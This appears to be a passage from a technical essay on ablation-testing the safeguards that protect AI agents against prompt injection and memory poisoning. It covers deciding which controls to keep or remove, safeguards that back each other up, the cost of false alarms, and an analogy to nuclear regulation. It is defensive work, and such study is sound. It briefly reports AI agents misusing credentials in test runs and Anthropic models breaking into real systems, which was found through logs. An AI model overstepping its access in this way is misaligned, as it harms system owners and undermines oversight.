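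| A change to a threshold, a routing or release rule, or stored examples | The substitution check on every routed stage that the change could affect |
| A shift in the share of attacks among the inputs reaching a stage | The substitution check, with recent inputs |
| A new exception or permission | The removal of each safeguard that still covers the exempted inputs |
| A new tool for the agent | The ablation, with attacks that use the tool |

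Some of these changes happen without the developer's knowledge. Yang's provider, for instance, answered some requests with an older model than the one specified. The developer can detect such changes by recording the model name given in each response and regularly rerunning a small, fixed set of attacks.

Even moving the same code to another computer can change verdicts. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş moved BARBICAN to a different type of machine, the arbitrator reversed 166 verdicts. Only two of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed, but the effect could be much larger in a stack where the arbitrator's verdicts have more influence.

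Gradual drift has no single event to trigger a test, so the developer also needs to test on a fixed schedule. None of these studies shows how long an ablation result stays valid. A developer could start with a short interval between tests and lengthen it if the results stay the same.

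## Deciding what to keep, repair or remove

Once the ablation is up to date, the developer has to decide whether to keep, repair or remove each safeguard. A safeguard's result suggests which to do, but only if enough evidence supports that result.

| Result | Evidence required | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing | Removing the safeguard, with everything else unchanged, lets more attacks succeed than chance would explain | Keep it, and consider adding a backup that works differently |
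| Redundant | Removing it changes nothing, but it stops attacks when the safeguard that covers for it is off | Keep it as a backup, or remove it and repeat the ablation |
| Alert without effect | It raises alerts, but switching it off changes no outcome in any configuration tested | Make the alert block the action, treat it as a log, or remove it |
| Harmful | More attacks succeed with it on, by more than chance would explain | Repair it, or switch it off for the affected model |
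| Untested | It never ran, no suitable attack reached it, or the test was too small to show an effect | Leave it in place and test it properly |

Labeling a control "harmful" requires as much evidence as giving it any other label. In *NRT-Bench*, the apparent harm with Claude Haiku 4.5 could have been due to chance. The evidence that delimiters are harmful on Qwen3-8B is stronger, because that effect passed the attribution test. This justifies switching them off for Qwen3-8B, but not for every model.

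A safeguard with no effect may be broken. Yin's gate, for example, never checked an email because it looked for the wrong field name. Correcting the name takes little work, so it makes sense to do this before deciding whether the gate is useful. After any repair, the developer has to repeat the ablation, because fixing one part can make the stack worse. BARBICAN's classifier released more attacks after it was repaired.

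### Two safeguards that cover for each other

A developer can do serious damage by acting on two correct ablation results at once. Suppose the email agent faces only attacks 11 to 70. The filter F and the judge J can each stop all 60 attacks alone, so removing just one of them lets none through. Each safeguard therefore appears removable, but if the developer removes both, all 60 attacks succeed.

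The same thing can happen with the full set of 100 attacks if the developer accepts an attack success rate of up to 20%. Removing either F or J keeps the rate within that limit, but removing both raises it to 75%.

To avoid this, the developer should remove one safeguard, then repeat the whole ablation on the smaller stack before considering another removal. The table shows, for each safeguard, how many more attacks would succeed if it were removed next.

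| Current stack | F | J | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, J, L and W | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| F, L and W, after removing J | 70 | – | 25 | 0 |
| J, L and W, after removing F | – | 60 | 15 | 0 |

Once J is gone, removing F lets through 70 more attacks instead of 10, so F has to stay. If the developer removes F first, J has to stay instead. Either order keeps the developer from removing both, but it is better to start with the safeguard whose removal does the least harm. Here that is J, because F and L together let through 5 attacks, while J and L let through 15.

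Repeating the whole ablation also shows changes in the effects of other safeguards. When J is gone, the effect of removing the allow-list L rises from 15 to 25, because J had been L's backup for attacks 71 to 80. A developer who retested only F would miss this.

### Keeping a backup

Removing safeguards one at a time keeps the system protected against today's attacks on today's model, but it can still remove every backup. In an example from So and colleagues, an automated process deleted three of the four login rules. The agent then misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, within the 5% limit. With the same remaining rule, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused credentials in 57.5% of runs.

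The original model could rely on either of two rules, but the weaker model depended mainly on the one that put the owner's name on each note. In So and colleagues' tests of the weaker model, stacks with this rule and at least one other had 2 cases of misuse in 200 runs. The name rule alone had 9 in 40, and stacks without it had 89 in 200. Misuse was much rarer with stronger models. On two of them, the stack that failed badly on Qwen3-30B had a misuse rate of at most 5%.

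So and colleagues also tested a stricter condition for removing a safeguard, which required the smaller stack to stay within the harm limit even if it lost any one of its remaining safeguards. With the final stacks chosen this way, agents running on the weaker model misused credentials in an average of 4% of runs, compared with 21% when the process checked only that each new stack stayed within the limit with all its safeguards working.

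With a limit of 20%, this condition would let the developer of the email agent remove only the warning banner W. If the developer removed either F or J and then lost the other, the attack success rate would rise to 75%. If the developer removed L and then lost either F or J, it would rise to 30%.

Keeping backups can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In So and colleagues' simulated operations service, the agent had only three steps per task, and following the safety rules used some of them. DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. The stricter condition kept harm within the limit by keeping three rules, which lowered task success by 35 percentage points. Protecting only the rule that made the agent ask an entry's owner before deleting it also kept harm within the limit, and lowered task success by 5 points. The developer would have had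 to decide whether the backups were worth losing another 30 points.

### Why false alarms add up

Most of an agent's traffic is harmless, so a safeguard's costs arise every day while its benefits may be rare. In a stack where any safeguard can block a message, an attack gets through only if every safeguard misses it. A harmless message gets through only if no safeguard raises a false alarm. If safeguard $i$ has a miss rate $m_i$ and a false alarm rate $f_i$, and all errors are independent, the rates for the stack are

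$$M=\prod_i m_i, \qquad F_{\text{stack}}=1-\prod_i(1-f_i)$$

Each new safeguard can stop only the attacks that the others miss, but it can raise a false alarm on almost any harmless message. For example, each one might miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 2% of harmless messages.

| Safeguards | Attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
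| 4 | 0.01% | 7.8% |

If the agent receives 10,000 harmless messages and 10 attacks a day, the fourth safeguard holds up another 188 harmless messages a day and stops one more attack about every 111 days. If someone spends a minute checking each held message, stopping that one attack takes about 350 hours of work. That much work may be reasonable if the attack could empty a company's bank account, but not if it would only send an embarrassing email.

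A stack of safeguards can raise more false alarms than tests of each safeguard alone predict, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did, so the developer has to measure the false alarm rate on the whole stack.

### Four memory safeguards on ordinary conversations

Safeguards vary widely in how much they reduce an agent's benign utility. In AutoDojo, CaMeL more than halved it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a case from AgentDojo in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, but Bhowmik's own experiment found much smaller losses.

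The experiment tested safeguards against memory poisoning, an attack that plants false text in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later treats it as fact. The test included no attacks. An agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations, stored what it considered worth remembering, and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran this three times without safeguards, three times with each of four safeguards, and three times with all four.

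Three of the safeguards check text before the agent stores it. Sanitisation searches for eight patterns typical of injections, the provenance check blocks anything that didn't come from the user, and anomaly detection uses a language model to flag turns that look suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, uses a language model to check whether each memory can be trusted when the agent retrieves it. The table shows what each safeguard blocked over all three runs and how it changed accuracy on the 200 questions answerable from the conversations.

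| Safeguard | Blocked | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

The full stack was 4.7 points more accurate than the unprotected agent, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking a turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, so the two agents were answering from different memories. Such differences can be large even when a safeguard does nothing. Accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with the provenance check on, although the check never blocked a turn. The experiment could also have missed a real loss of accuracy of one or two points.

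The combined token use was the sum of each control's use, since only anomaly detection and the reranker call a language model. False alarms hardly accumulated, but the filters that check text before storage together blocked only three turns per run, so traffic that triggers more alarms might give a different result.

Accuracy also did not reveal most of the reranker's mistakes. The reranker withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, reviewers found good reason to distrust only 2, while 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases. Withholding relevant memories might do more harm in an agent that acts on them than in one that answers questions. Bhowmik suggests showing the reranker the question and the original conversation turn. This repair is untested and would use more tokens.

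An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the agents with and without the reranker used different models, and changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. A developer relying on the reported result could have removed the reranker because of a loss that came mostly from the model.

The experiment measured only the drawbacks of the four safeguards, so it can't show whether the benefits of any safeguard outweigh them. The provenance check had no chance to raise a false alarm, because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. That check belongs in the "untested" row of the decision table.

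### Reasons to keep a safeguard with no measured effect

A safeguard may be useful against attacks that the test left out. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, excessive-agency findings disappeared only in the full stack, which had two controls that the other versions lacked. If the test set had not included that type of attack, those two controls would have looked useless.

A safeguard can also seem to do nothing because the model already does what the safeguard requires. When So and colleagues deleted the instructions that told a customer-service agent to check a user's identity and ask for confirmation before making changes, the rate of violations changed by at most 5 percentage points. Without the confirmation rule, the agent still asked before all 136 changes it made, and the tools enforced the identity check. The confirmation rule is easy to keep and might matter if the developer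 switches to a model that doesn't ask on its own.

Some controls help only after an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes comprehensive logs of the agent's actions in its minimal set of protections. A log doesn't stop attacks by itself, so an ablation would show no effect from removing it, but Anthropic needed its saved transcripts to discover that its models had broken into real systems. Schneier similarly considers the best defences against terrorism to be largely invisible: investigation, intelligence and emergency response.

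A visible control might also deter attackers, which ablation can't measure because the experimenter launches the same attacks whether or not the control is visible. I expect this benefit to be small for automated attacks, since a failed attempt takes the attacker very little effort. A control that only looks effective also stops deterring anyone who tests it.

Schneier defends security theatre for people who feel less safe than they are. He argues that tamper-resistant packaging on medicines does little to stop a poisoner, who can inject poison through the seal, but that it reduced the public's fear to a level closer to the actual risk, which was very small. Theatre can also protect an organisation in court, where the absence of a visible precaution may sway a jury. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* adds that many people wouldn't have flown before 2001 without airport checkpoints,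 even though the checkpoints did little to prevent hijackings.

These arguments are weaker for AI agents if users already trust them too much. A reassuring banner makes such users overestimate their safety even more, which Schneier also considers harmful. He still thinks security theatre is usually a bad trade-off.

### Reasons to remove it

The simplest reason to remove a safeguard is that it uses resources and attention. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that every stage of a layered safeguard adds delay, memory use or another call to a model. Schneier lists money, time and concentration among the things that security theatre uses up. In the email example, someone who reads all 90 of W's alerts has less attention for the five attacks that succeed, and may learn to ignore the banner.

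A useless control can also give false assurance. A manager who sees four controls listed may approve access to a more sensitive inbox, although only three of them stop anything. Renaming W as a notification would prevent this mistake while keeping W in place.

Each extra safeguard is also more software that can fail or be attacked. When Bhowmik first combined the four memory safeguards, a fault prevented the reranker from accessing the stored memories, so it failed on every question. The crash made the fault easy to notice, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. A safeguard that uses a language model also gives the attacker another model to manipulate, and Narisetty and colleagues tried this with the model in Progent.

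A safeguard that uses few resources and interrupts nobody needs little justification. If a safeguard calls a model on every message or asks a person to respond, the developer should be able to name the threat or model change it guards against and test it under those conditions. If it still has no effect, there is a strong case for removing it.

### How nuclear regulation relaxes requirements

The developer can also keep a safeguard but spend less on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a similar choice for nuclear power plant equipment under 10 CFR 50.69, a rule it adopted in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004). Plants had traditionally divided their equipment into "safety-related" and everything else, and safety-related equipment had to meet extra requirements, such as those for testing and quality assurance. The rule lets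 operators also consider how much each part contributes to safety.

| | Contributes significantly to safety | Contributes little to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Officially safety-related | Class 1: extra requirements stay in force | Class 3: operators may relax the extra requirements |
| Not officially safety-related | Class 2: must perform as the safety analysis assumes | Class 4: no special requirements under the rule |

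For an agent, the warning in Hermes's message header would belong in class 2, because it stopped attacks although nobody had listed it as a safeguard. J might belong in class 3. Under the NRC's 2006 guide to the rule, operators may accept less assurance that class 3 parts will work, but they may not remove the parts from the plant or let them lose their function.

eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the online text of the rule, also sets conditions for this relaxation. Operators must classify whole systems rather than individual parts, which makes it harder to overlook a case like F and J, such as two pumps that each look unimportant because the other is there. Operators must also preserve defence in depth, consider whether one cause could disable several parts, and show that any increase in the risk of serious accidents is small.

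A panel with expertise in plant operation, engineering and risk analysis classifies the parts. Operators record the reasons before relaxing any requirements, keep inspecting and testing class 3 parts, and correct faults promptly. They also review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages, usually every three or four years. An agent's model or software may change several times in that period, so its developer would need to review its own classification much more often.

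It is hard to know how much less reliable a part will become when it gets less attention. A draft of the nuclear industry's guidance tested the effect by assuming that failure rates rose fivefold. An advisory committee to the NRC found the justification for that number weak and asked for a stronger one. AI agent developers have the same problem and less data on how quickly safeguards deteriorate. Their safeguards also face attackers who look for neglected weaknesses, a threat that pumps and valves normally don't face.

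According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let operators use risk calculations to justify more low-risk changes without prior approval. Operators would still have to consider defence in depth and safety margins.

Under this approach, the email agent's developer would keep J running but could test it less often than F and L, or move it to a cheaper model if it still stopped the same attacks. The developer would also record that J is the backup for F on attacks 11 to 70 and for L on attacks 71 to 80, so that anyone who later wants to change F or L knows to test J first.
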